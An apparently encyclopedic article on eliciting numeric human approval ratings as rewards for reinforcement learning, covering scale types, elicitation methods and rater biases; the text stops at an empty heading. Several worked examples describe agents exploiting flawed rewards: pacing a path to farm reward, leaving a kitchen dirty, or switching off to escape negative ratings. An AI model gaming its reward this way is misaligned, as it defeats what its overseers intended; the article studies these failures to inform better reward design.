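# Numeric approval ratings of states as a source of reward: elicitation, reliability and comparison with behaviour

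## States, rewards and what a rating has to measure

A numeric approval rating is a number that a person gives to say how much they approve of a state of the world. Researchers in artificial intelligence collect these ratings because they can serve as rewards for learning systems. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the system (the *agent*) acts, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It is easy to write down a reward for a board game, such as one point for a win and nothing for a loss, but nobody has a formula for a well-kept house or a considerate reply to a letter. In such cases, researchers can show people situations, ask them for ratings, and train the agent on the answers.

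A *state* is a description of an agent's situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing more about the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), a mathematical study of how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function, uses a more general form in which the number depends on the state, the action and the next state. Approval of a state needs only the simplest form, R(s), which depends on the state alone.

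The agent tries to make the *return* large. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later counts for nine tenths as much. Since the same action can lead to different outcomes, the agent compares policies by *expected* return, the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

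A household robot that clears up after dinner can leave the kitchen clean, clean but with a broken plate, dirty, or flooded. Suppose the owner's underlying approval of those four states is 9, 5, 3 and 0. The ratings the owner reports may differ from these values. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three clean evenings in a row give a return of 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 24.39. A flood on the first evening followed by two clean ones gives 0 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 15.39.

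The robot does not start with those four numbers, so somebody has to supply evidence about them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six types of human feedback, three of which cover most of the field. In a rating, a person gives a number to a state or a stretch of behaviour, say from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two items is better. In a demonstration, a person does the task, and a program can then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour.

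### Why ask, when one could watch

When an owner shows a robot how to clear up a kitchen, each demonstration ends with a clean kitchen. The recordings contain no floods and hardly any broken plates, so they are poor evidence of how much worse a flood would be than a broken plate. But anyone can give a numeric rating to a picture of a flooded kitchen, without having to flood one.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue for learning rewards from people so that agents behave as their users intend. Some outcomes are too harmful for feedback to wait until they have happened, so the user has to be able to mark a state as bad before the agent reaches it. They add that acting is often a clumsy way to communicate. For example, it is easier to tell a robot that you would like coffee at eight every morning than to make coffee at eight for several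 days while it watches. They also assume that for many tasks, judging a result takes less skill than producing it, although they concede exceptions, such as questions with a yes-or-no answer.

They did not think asking would be easy. Artificial scenes of states no agent has visited might leave out important details or make no sense to the viewer, and people are generally poor at training agents by giving numerical rewards directly.

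*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a working procedure called ReQueST. A program first learns from random exploration how the environment responds to actions. It then composes imaginary stretches of behaviour. It chooses some because the current *reward model* (the neural network that predicts the user's rewards) makes uncertain predictions about them, some because the model predicts very high or very low reward, and some because they are unlike anything in the model's training data. The user labels each step good, unsafe or neutral, the program retrains the reward model on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

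In one test the agent had to cross a flat map to a goal without entering a trap. The ReQueST reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Rival methods, which were limited to queries about states an agent had reached in training, found no unsafe states and produced agents that failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues had deliberately placed the trap where those methods would seldom reach it, and they simulated the users with programs that applied a known reward function. The result therefore supports the reasoning behind asking about unvisited states, but it does not show how well people would answer.

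*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) brought in human raters. The agent had to eat apples in a three-dimensional arena, which in one version had a cliff at the edge. Paid contractors watched short clips generated by the program and used a mouse to draw a curve showing the reward, from −1 to 1, that they thought each moment deserved. About ten hours of drawing sufficed, on top of 160 hours in which other contractors steered through the arena so that the program could learn how it worked. In the cliff version, the agent had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, and once trained it ate two of the three apples on average. A single contractor drew the curves in each of the two rounds, so the experiment does not show whether different people would have drawn the same ones.

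The approach is still in use. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also trains a reward model on human feedback about behaviour inside a learned simulation, and cites ReQueST as the method closest to its own.

### Order is not enough

Suppose the owner's ratings rank the four kitchens correctly and carry no other information. If every action led to one known state, and only tonight mattered, this ranking would be enough for the robot to choose the action with the best result.

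Suppose the robot must choose between an old dishwasher and washing by hand. The dishwasher leaves the kitchen clean half the time and floods it the other half. Washing by hand always leaves the kitchen clean but breaks one plate. On the owner's underlying approval, the dishwasher averages (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and washing by hand scores 5, so the robot should wash by hand. Squaring the approval values keeps them in the same order, but the dishwasher now averages 40.5 and washing by hand scores 25, so the robot chooses the dishwasher.

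| Outcome | Approval | Doubled, plus 10 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 28 | 81 |
| Clean, broken plate | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Dirty | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Flooded | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Even chance of clean or flooded | 4.5 | 19 | 40.5 |

The usual terms for this problem come from S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any change that keeps the order is harmless. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by a constant and adding another, which loses no information. The third column of the table applies the same kind of change to the kitchens' numbers, and the robot's choice stays the same because 19 is still below 20. Stevens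 also proposed a test: if a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared, it is not an interval scale. The robot's numbers no longer serve their purpose after squaring, so the robot needs an interval scale.

This is because expected return is an average. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's principle with lengths: inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a researcher should use only statistics that do not depend on which unit the ruler shows. A mean meets this condition on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one. Statisticians have disputed Stevens's categories for decades, and Velleman and Wilkinson reject them as a guide to data analysis in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. The robot's difficulty follows from arithmetic and does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

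For a robot that faces risk, a claim about the size of a gap in approval is also a claim about which gambles the owner would accept. If the ratings of 9 and 5 are right, a dishwasher that worked five times in nine would be exactly as good as the certain loss of a plate, because 5/9 × 9 = 5. If the squares of those ratings are right instead, the break-even point drops to 25 in 81, or about 31%. Skalse and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical result that a consistent set of preferences between gambles fixes a person's numbers only up to multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of another constant.

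An owner might feel that a broken plate sits a little above the midpoint between clean and flooded, yet refuse any gamble with a serious chance of a flood. An agent that maximises expected return has no separate setting for caution, so the ratings must already include whatever caution the owner wants. A person who is asked only "how much do you approve of this?" may have no reason to include it.

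The same problem arises without chance, because returns add rewards over time and addition also requires an interval scale. At γ = 0.9, a clean kitchen tonight and a flood tomorrow total 9 + 0 = 9, while a broken plate on both evenings totals 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. Squaring the ratings changes the totals to 81 and 47.5, so the choice flips again.

An interval scale is not enough when an agent can affect how long a task lasts, because the zero point then matters as well as the gaps between ratings. If every course of action lasts equally long, adding a constant to every rating does not change which one is best. But suppose the kitchen ratings are all lowered by 10, to −1, −5, −7 and −10, and the robot can switch itself off at any time and receive zero reward from then on. Its best policy is now to switch itself off immediately.

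Two theoretical results show how general the problem is. Skalse and colleagues asked which kinds of evidence, in unlimited supply, would determine a reward function well enough to compute the best policy in a fixed environment. Most kinds would, but error-free comparisons would not wherever actions have uncertain effects, because they show only which option is better, not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved a related result for language models, that no training method based only on which of two responses is better can always select the model its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one question, and its rival improves the style of two other answers. The rival wins two comparisons to one, but if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is better.

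Whitfill and Slocum warn that ratings do not solve the problem just because they are numbers and comparisons are not. On an ordinary five-point form, a response that scores 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one that scores 1. A risk-neutral robot does not need such ratios to be meaningful, but it does need equal steps, and a five-point form does not guarantee that the step from 1 to 2 matches the step from 4 to 5. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were really ordinal. He tolerated averaging them because it often led to fruitful results, but noted that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

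### Repeating a number and getting it right

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If the owner rates the kitchen with the broken plate 5 on Monday and 5 on Friday, that rating is reliable. Even a small error can change what the robot does. Washing by hand beats the dishwasher by only half a point, so if the owner is tired one evening and rates that kitchen 4, the robot will use the dishwasher instead. If such errors fall equally above and below the true rating, a researcher can ask several times and take the average.

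*Validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what the researcher wants to measure, and asking again does not improve it. An owner might rate the four kitchens 9, 7, 5 and 0 every time. The order is right and the reliability is perfect, but the middle numbers are too high. If the robot were offered a dishwasher that works seven times in ten, it would compute 6.3 for the dishwasher and 7 for washing by hand, and so wash by hand. The owner's underlying approval favours the dishwasher, at 6.3 against 5.

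In the apple experiment, Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to base the curve on the distance to the nearest visible apple, with higher values for being closer and negative values near danger. A contractor who followed that instruction exactly would draw the same curve at every viewing, but the curve would measure nearness, whereas the researchers wanted the agent to eat the apples. They recognised that the best policy for such a reward is to walk up to an apple and stay there, so they added a rule by hand. It gave a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as happens when the agent eats the apple in front of it. Steadier drawing would not have removed the need for this rule, because the curve would still have measured nearness.

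## How people are asked for a number

The contractors in the apple experiment drew curves, but there are several older ways to ask for a number. Psychologists developed category scales, the visual analogue scale and magnitude estimation to measure sensations and attitudes. Health economists use the standard gamble and the time trade-off to work out how much good a treatment does. Each procedure turns an answer into a number using a rule that depends on an assumption about how people answer. The four kitchens can illustrate these rules. The owner's underlying approval is again 9 for a clean kitchen, 5 for a clean one with a broken plate, 3 for a dirty one and 0 for a flooded one.

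### Boxes and lines

On a category scale, a person picks one of a few options. To measure call quality, for example, telephone engineers ask listeners to choose one of five words from "bad" to "excellent", then score the words from 1 to 5 and report the mean. This loses detail. An owner who picks the middle word for the kitchen with the broken plate gives it a 3, whether they nearly picked the word above or the word below. A scale from 0 to 10 loses less detail because it has eleven options, but the owner still has to decide how much better a kitchen must be to move up a point.

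Researchers who learn rewards from rating categories disagree about whether to treat the steps between categories as equal. Metz and colleagues treat ratings from 1 to 10 as plain numbers. They train the reward model so that its predicted rewards over a clip add up to the clip's rating, so a clip rated 8 must have twice the total predicted reward of a clip rated 4.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings. People watch clips of a simulated robot and sort them into numbered classes, such as 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. The program draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the return that the reward model predicts, and corrects the model wherever this ranking differs from the human one. Because the method ignores the distance between classes, the classes can change during training. Early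 on, when nearly all the behaviour is poor, raters can use several classes to distinguish bad clips from worse ones. The program later merges those into a single low class, and it adds a new class when a clip falls outside the existing range. The drawback is that a rating never directly shows how much better one class is than the next.

A visual analogue scale uses a line instead of boxes. *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations* (Parkin and Devlin, 2004) describes a version that health researchers often use, a vertical line 20 centimetres long, drawn like a thermometer, with the worst imaginable health state at 0 and the best at 100. The person marks each state on the line, and the height of the mark gives the value. If the owner has a 20-centimetre line from "flooded" to "clean" and marks the kitchen with the broken plate 11 centimetres up, that kitchen scores 11/20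 × 100 = 55. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients put a cross on a line 100 millimetres long, so each millimetre counted as one point.

The score has no meaning without the labels at each end of the scale. If the bottom label were "worst kitchen imaginable", the owner might picture a fire. The flood would then score some way above zero, and the dirty kitchen and the one with the broken plate would also get higher scores than before.

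The labels fix the two ends, but the person also needs a rule for spacing states between them. Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, asked 172 Swedish and Dutch students to rank six descriptions of back pain and rheumatism, and then to place them on a line from immediate death (0) to full health (100). They told the students to put states close together if they differed slightly in attractiveness and further apart if they differed widely. If v stands for the position on the line, the students were supposed to arrange the states so that

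v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d)

whenever they preferred a to b at least as strongly as they preferred c to d. Positions that satisfy this condition form an interval scale of strength of preference.

How strongly a person prefers one state to another does not determine which gambles they would accept. Parkin and Devlin give an example in which a person places slight trouble with walking at 0.90 and a far worse state at 0.02, on a scale where full health is 1. A treatment for the trouble with walking has a 90% chance of restoring full health and a 10% chance of causing the far worse state. Its average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.902, slightly above 0.90, so a program that maximises the average would recommend the treatment, but many people would refuse it.

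Parkin and Devlin still defend the scale for public spending decisions, because they think the theoretical advantage of gamble-based methods applies only to decisions for individuals. That defence does not apply to a household robot, which takes risks on behalf of one owner.

### Judging ratios

S. S. Stevens developed magnitude estimation, which can be done with or without a reference item. With one, the experimenter shows an observer a light, says that its brightness is 10, and asks the observer to rate other lights in proportion, so a light that looks twice as bright gets 20. Without one, the observer gives the first light any number and rates later lights in proportion to it.

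Stevens found that the numbers people give follow a power law, ψ = kIᵃ, where ψ is the number reported, I is the physical intensity, k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on the sense involved. For brightness the exponent is about one third, so a light has to become about eight times as intense before people double their number.

Stevens's method is meant to produce a *ratio scale*, which carries more information than an interval scale. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so one thing can be twice as long as another. Approval fits a ratio scale badly, because people disapprove of some states, and "twice as much approval" means nothing when one state is liked and the other disliked. An owner could instead judge how much worse each kitchen is than a clean one. The underlying badness is then 4 for the broken plate, 6 for the dirty kitchen and 9 for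 the flood. If the researcher sets the broken plate at 10, the owner should answer 15 for the dirty kitchen and 22.5 for the flood.

Without a reference, one member of the household might answer 4, 6 and 9 and another 40, 60 and 90. Researchers usually make such answers comparable by dividing each person's numbers by their geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Here the geometric means are 6 and 60, so both sets of answers become 0.67, 1 and 1.5. The division removes an arbitrary choice of unit, but it also removes a real difference if the second person minds a mess ten times as much. The method also assumes that people can sense ratios in their own disapproval. No instrument measures disapproval, so researchers cannot compare people's numbers with a meter reading, as they can when people rate the brightness of a light.

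### Paying in risk

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a bet, and the number comes from the odds. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, set out the reasoning. *Utility* is the economists' name for a number that expresses how good an outcome is for someone, on a scale where the better gamble always has the higher average. The zero and the unit of such a scale are free choices, so the best outcome can have utility 1 and the worst 0. The interviewer offers either the state in question for certain, or a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and probability 1 − p of the worst. The interviewer then varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. At that point their utilities must be equal:

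u(state) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

In the kitchen example, the certain outcome is a broken plate, and the gamble is a dishwasher that leaves the kitchen clean with probability p and otherwise floods it. The owner's break-even point is again p = 5/9, so the broken plate has a utility of 0.56.

A more cautious owner might insist on a dishwasher that works eight times in ten. The kitchen with the broken plate then has a utility of 0.8, or 7.2 out of 9, even if the owner would mark it only 55 points up a line. Bleichrodt and Johannesson explain that a gamble utility combines strength of preference with attitude to risk, and that the two cannot be separated within it. A gamble utility therefore suits a robot whose rewards have to include the owner's caution.

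In medicine the worst outcome is usually death. *What utility scores do mental health service users* gives the example of someone who cannot decide whether to accept a 10% risk of death for a 90% chance of full health, which means their current state has a utility of 0.9. But the method works with any best and worst outcomes. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, an interviewer might offer a patient a choice between a good breast reconstruction for certain and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one. If the patient took the gamble, the interviewer lowered the chance of the excellent result to 90%, and kept lowering it until the patient preferred the certain result. In the oesophageal cancer study, interviewers showed the odds on a board and alternated between high and low chances instead of moving steadily in one direction.

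The derivation assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by the stated odds. Wakker and Stiggelbout's *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices* cites abundant evidence that people do not, and concludes that the method overstates the value of impaired health.

### Paying in time

The time trade-off uses years of life instead of risk. The interviewer describes a state and offers a choice between t years in that state and fewer years (x) in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer varies x until the person finds the options equally good. *Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013), a review of how researchers carry out the method, reports a general view that a series of choices works better than asking for the final value of x outright. A common approach is to halve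 the remaining range after each answer.

If full health is worth 1 a year, death 0 and the state v, then over the same t years

x × 1 + (t − x) × 0 = t × v, so v = x/t

*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* uses the example of a person who would give up 2 years out of 10 to regain full health, so their current state is worth 8/10 = 0.8. The same method could be applied to evenings in a kitchen. If a clean kitchen is rated 9, a broken plate 5 and a flooded kitchen 0, then nine evenings with a broken plate are as good as five clean evenings followed by four flooded ones, since 9 × 5 = 5 × 9 + 4 × 0. The broken plate is therefore worth 5/9 of a clean kitchen.

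The formula assumes that a year counts the same whenever it comes, which is not true for people who care less about later years or for any agent with a discount factor below 1. Suppose the person in the Crohn's example discounts at γ = 0.9 a year. The eight healthy years are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁷ = 5.695, and ten healthy years would be worth 6.513. The state is therefore worth 5.695/6.513 = 0.87, rather than the 0.8 the formula gives. Attema and colleagues report that researchers who ignore discounting also underestimate the values in practice.

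Many people also refuse to trade. Attema and colleagues cite an earlier review in which, on average, 57% of respondents would not give up any time. The formula assigns a value of 1, the same as full health, to every state those people judged.

Some states seem worse than death, but the basic question cannot give them a negative value because nobody can live fewer than zero years. A common remedy is to offer a choice between immediate death and a life with x years in full health and t − x years in the bad state. When the two options seem equally good, the state's value v satisfies x + (t − x)v = 0, so v = −x/(t − x). If five healthy years just make up for five bad ones, the value is −1. But if someone needs nine years and nine months of health to make up for three months in the state, the value is −9.75/0.25 = −39, and a single such answer can dominate an average.

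Researchers often shrink negative values by dividing v by 1 − v, which turns −39 into −0.975 and −1 into −0.5. This preserves the order of the values but not the gaps between them, so the scale is no longer an interval scale for the worst states. For an agent learning which outcomes to avoid almost no matter what, the gaps between those states matter most.

*Time to tweak the TTO* describes an alternative that puts ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. If a person finds this combination as good as 13 years in full health, then 10 + 10v = 13, so the state's value, v, is 0.3. The value cannot fall below −1, because the answer cannot go below zero years, even for someone who would rather die at once than live through the combination.

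The choice of trade-off can depend on what is being rated. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* used risk rather than time because seizures are short and intermittent, which makes them awkward to trade against days of life. Money is another option, which Whitfill and Slocum propose for rating the answers of language models.

### Asking about rewards

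A robot may need rewards for thousands of states, too many to ask a person to go through a full standard gamble for each one. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier reduce the work by asking only yes-or-no questions and stopping once the answers are good enough for a decision. A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task, made up of the states, actions, outcome probabilities and rewards introduced earlier. A typical question is whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some number b. Few people could answer that directly, but it can be posed as a choice between having this outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability b and the worst otherwise. Choosing the certain outcome means that the reward is at least b on a scale from 0 to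 1.

The program chooses actions by *minimax regret*. For each option, it calculates the most the owner could lose by not having the best alternative, across all values consistent with the owner's answers so far, and it picks the option with the smallest such loss. For example, the dishwasher works half the time and has an average value of 0.5, while washing by hand always breaks a plate and has an unknown value v. Before any questions, v could be anything from 0 to 1, so either choice could be worse than the other by up to 0.5. The program asks whether the owner prefers a broken plate to an even chance of a clean or flooded kitchen, and the owner says yes. This means v is at least 0.5, so washing by hand cannot be the worse option, and the program can stop without finding the exact value of v, which is 0.56.

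A closer decision takes more questions. If the dishwasher works six times in ten, the program can keep halving the range in which v might lie. A yes at 0.5 followed by a no at 0.75 and a no at 0.625 puts v between 0.5 and 0.625. The owner can then lose at most 0.025 by choosing the dishwasher, and further questions may not be worth asking. Regan and Boutilier used simulated answers in their tests, so the tests did not cover people who misjudge odds or who answer about an action's long-run consequences when asked about its immediate reward.

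Halving reduces the number of questions about each state, but the number of states can still be enormous. A kitchen with ten features, such as the floor and the worktop, each in one of three conditions, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Regan and Boutilier, in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, deal with tasks in which the reward is a sum of contributions from the features. The owner can then judge each feature's middle condition by comparing it with a gamble between the feature's best and worst conditions, while everything else stays fixed. This takes ten gambles, plus ten more to set the features' relative weights.

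Twenty numbers thus replace 59,049, as long as each feature contributes separately. But features may interact. A wet floor, for example, matters more when a loose electric cable is lying on it. Braziunas and Boutilier therefore put features that interact into the same group and ask about one group at a time. Small groups also make the questions easier to answer, since they note that people struggle to weigh more than five or six features at once.

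### Labelling steps and drawing curves

In the ReQueST procedure of Reddy and colleagues, users label each *transition*, or step from one state to the next, as good, neutral or unsafe instead of giving it a number. The designer assigns a fixed reward to each label. The reward model predicts the probability of each label for a new step and averages the fixed rewards, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the designer sets good at 1, neutral at 0 and unsafe at −10. A step with a predicted 70% chance of being neutral and 30% chance of being unsafe then gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3. If the designer had set unsafe at −1, the same labels would give −0.3, and the agent would accept far more danger. The users' labels therefore supply only the order, and the designer determines how cautious the agent is by choosing the size of the gap between neutral and unsafe.

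Imagined steps also have to make sense to the person labelling them. Reddy and colleagues included a setting that makes the imagined behaviour more realistic but less informative. In a car-racing game, the program did best when it was restricted to behaviour that its learned simulator predicted as possible. In the map task, the program had to ignore that restriction, or it would never have asked about the trap. The researchers warn that people may find strange scenes hard to interpret, a problem their simulated users could not have.

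*Reward sketching* collects a number for every frame of a video. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues used it to teach a robot arm to lift and stack objects. The annotator moves a cursor along the video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how far the robot has progressed towards the goal. A green zone at the top of the graph is reserved for frames in which the robot has succeeded. One annotator can produce hundreds of values a minute. A reward function learned from these values then scores all the robot's past recordings, including those made for other tasks. Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that progress is hard to draw for walking, which repeats the same movements, and for tasks in which speed matters.

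Cabi and colleagues trained their reward model mainly on the order of values in the curves, rather than treating them as interval data, because annotators largely agreed on which moments in a video were better but often used different overall scales. If one frame's sketched value was more than 0.2 above another's in the same video, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. Sketched rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore imposed the same constraint. A second rule separated successful frames from unsuccessful ones, which gave the model a common reference point across videos.

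In the apple experiment, Rahtz and colleagues instead trained their reward model to reproduce the sketched values themselves. Only one contractor sketched in each round, so they had less reason to worry about people using different scales. Their sketching was much slower, at about 25,000 values in ten hours, or roughly 40 a minute.

For each procedure, the table gives the person's task, the main assumption behind the numbers, and the kind of scale the numbers form if that assumption holds.

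| Procedure | What the person has to do | Main assumption | Scale it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category scale | Pick one of a few options | The steps are equal, if anyone averages the scores | Ordinal; interval only with equal steps |
| Visual analogue scale | Place states between two labelled ends | Distances match strength of preference | Interval, but without attitude to risk |
| Magnitude estimation | Give numbers in proportion to a feeling | People can judge ratios, and zero has a meaning | Ratio |
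| Standard gamble | Find the odds at which a gamble equals a sure outcome | People value gambles by their average and take odds at face value | Interval, including attitude to risk |
| Time trade-off | Find how much healthy time equals a longer time in the state | Every year counts equally | Interval, with death at 0 and full health at 1 |
| Yes-or-no reward query | Choose between a sure outcome and a gamble | The same as for the standard gamble | Upper and lower limits on an interval scale |
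| Label for an imagined step | Call the step good, neutral or unsafe | The designer's fixed rewards match the user's gaps | Ordinal; the designer supplies the gaps |
| Reward sketch | Draw a curve of progress over a video | The annotator keeps to one scale from video to video | Interval if the annotator does; otherwise ordinal within each video |

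## What people judge when they rate a state

To learn a reward function for the kitchen, the robot needs ratings of how much the owner approves of each state in itself, since the robot calculates the total reward over time. But the owner may also consider what will happen to the kitchen next, what it looked like before, how hard the robot has worked, or what the robot ought to learn, and any of these can change the rating.

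An owner who expects the robot to clean a dirty kitchen by tomorrow may rate the kitchen's prospects. The technical name for a state's prospects is its *value*, the expected return from that state onwards. Over three evenings at γ = 0.9, a dirty kitchen followed by two clean ones is worth 3 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 18.39. A kitchen with a broken plate is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55, because the plate stays broken. An owner who rates prospects therefore puts the dirty kitchen above the one with the broken plate, despite liking it less tonight.

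A robot that treats values as rewards counts future rewards twice, once in each rating and again when it adds the ratings up. Suppose it cannot clean the kitchen without breaking a plate. It receives 18.39 every evening for leaving the kitchen dirty and 13.55 for cleaning it, so it leaves the kitchen dirty and keeps receiving a rating that includes credit for future cleaning, though it never cleans.

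An owner who rates progress gives a dirty kitchen +3 if it was flooded an hour ago and −6 if it was clean then. An owner who rates effort might add a point because the robot has been scrubbing all evening. An owner who wants to teach the robot to be careful with crockery might give the state with the broken plate a 0, although their real approval of it is 5.

Most experiments on this question asked people to score an agent's actions or compare clips of its behaviour. They show what people attend to when they give feedback, but are only indirect evidence of how people rate a single state.

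### The next step and the usual standard

A learning program normally treats a reward as feedback on what the agent has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) found that people training a simulated robot also used rewards to guide what it did next. A trainer might press the reward button when the robot stops at the sink, meaning "now wash up", and the program would record that standing at the sink is good. Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot so that people could guide it, and it learned significantly better in a second user study. *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) also found that people changed how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

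People also judge an agent against its own past. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two rounds, the "bad" dog cut across the forbidden squares, the "alright" dog took a safe detour and the "good" dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants scored each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

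The first step of the third round was identical for everyone, but its average score was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

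A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of action a in state s is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return if the agent behaves as usual from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then behaves as usual. Suppose only tonight matters, and a flooded kitchen is worth 0, a broken plate 5 and a clean kitchen 9. Breaking a plate then has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5 for a robot that usually floods the kitchen, and 5 − 9 = −4 for one that usually leaves it clean. Once the robot always leaves the kitchen clean, doing so again has an advantage of 9 − 9 = 0. A program that stored these advantages as rewards for states could assign +5 to a broken plate, recorded when the robot still usually flooded the kitchen, and 0 to a clean kitchen.

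The advantage explains the change of sign in the dog experiment, but not every score. A detour after two identical detours is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people scored its first step at −18.3. They had seen examples of all three kinds of behaviour beforehand, so they may also have been comparing the detour with the shortest route.

Feedback of this kind is still useful if the program treats it as an advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that does this, and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later version also converges when the feedback equals the advantage. The older TAMER algorithm instead assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of the action, not on how the agent usually behaves. *Recent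 Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this a policy-independent assumption.

### Rewards as messages

If an owner gives a robot +6 for cleaning a dirty kitchen and −2 for dirtying a clean one, the robot gains 4 points, before discounting, each time it makes a mess and clears it up. A loop that returns an agent to its starting point with a net gain is called a *positive reward cycle*. The owner meant that cleaning is right and making a mess is wrong. A robot that reads the numbers as messages learns this, but one that maximises reward will keep repeating the cycle.

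Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used such loops to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. In their first experiment, 39 people taught virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. Each of 24 trials showed a different dog taking one step, and together the trials covered every possible step on the nine-tile map. Participants scored each step from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats). They also judged whether a dog would accept various mixtures of punishment and reward, such as two scoldings followed by three rounds of praise. Judged by each participant's own answers about these mixtures, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that gave the dog a net gain. A dog that walked one such loop, up the path and back through the garden, would have gained 1.20 points on average.

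Fifteen participants gave feedback that closely matched the idea of a message, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 scored the kind of tile the dog stepped onto, so a dog on the path earned a reward even when it was walking away from the house. These 16 came closest to rating states, but their scores would still mislead a dog that maximises reward. Entering the house ends the task, so as long as path tiles earn positive rewards, the dog can collect more by pacing up and down the path and never finishing. The position of zero also caused the problem in the kitchen example, where the robot switched itself off to escape negative rewards after the ratings were lowered by 10.

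People might remove the loops as a dog improves. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog whose improvement the researchers had programmed in advance. On the last day, the garden loop still yielded an average reward of 0.67. When 41 other people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days in a row, the researchers could not distinguish the loop's average reward from zero, although people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

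A stronger test is whether people change their feedback when the learner exploits it. Ho and colleagues had 180 people train virtual dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs maximised reward and others tried to infer what the teacher wanted. People taught the inferring dogs the whole task, but most of the reward-maximising dogs learned only to stay on the path, where they kept collecting rewards without entering the house. Their teachers cut the rewards for intermediate steps no more than the other teachers did. Simulated teachers showed that every type of learner could be taught the task, by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing straying or walking backwards.

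### Partial credit

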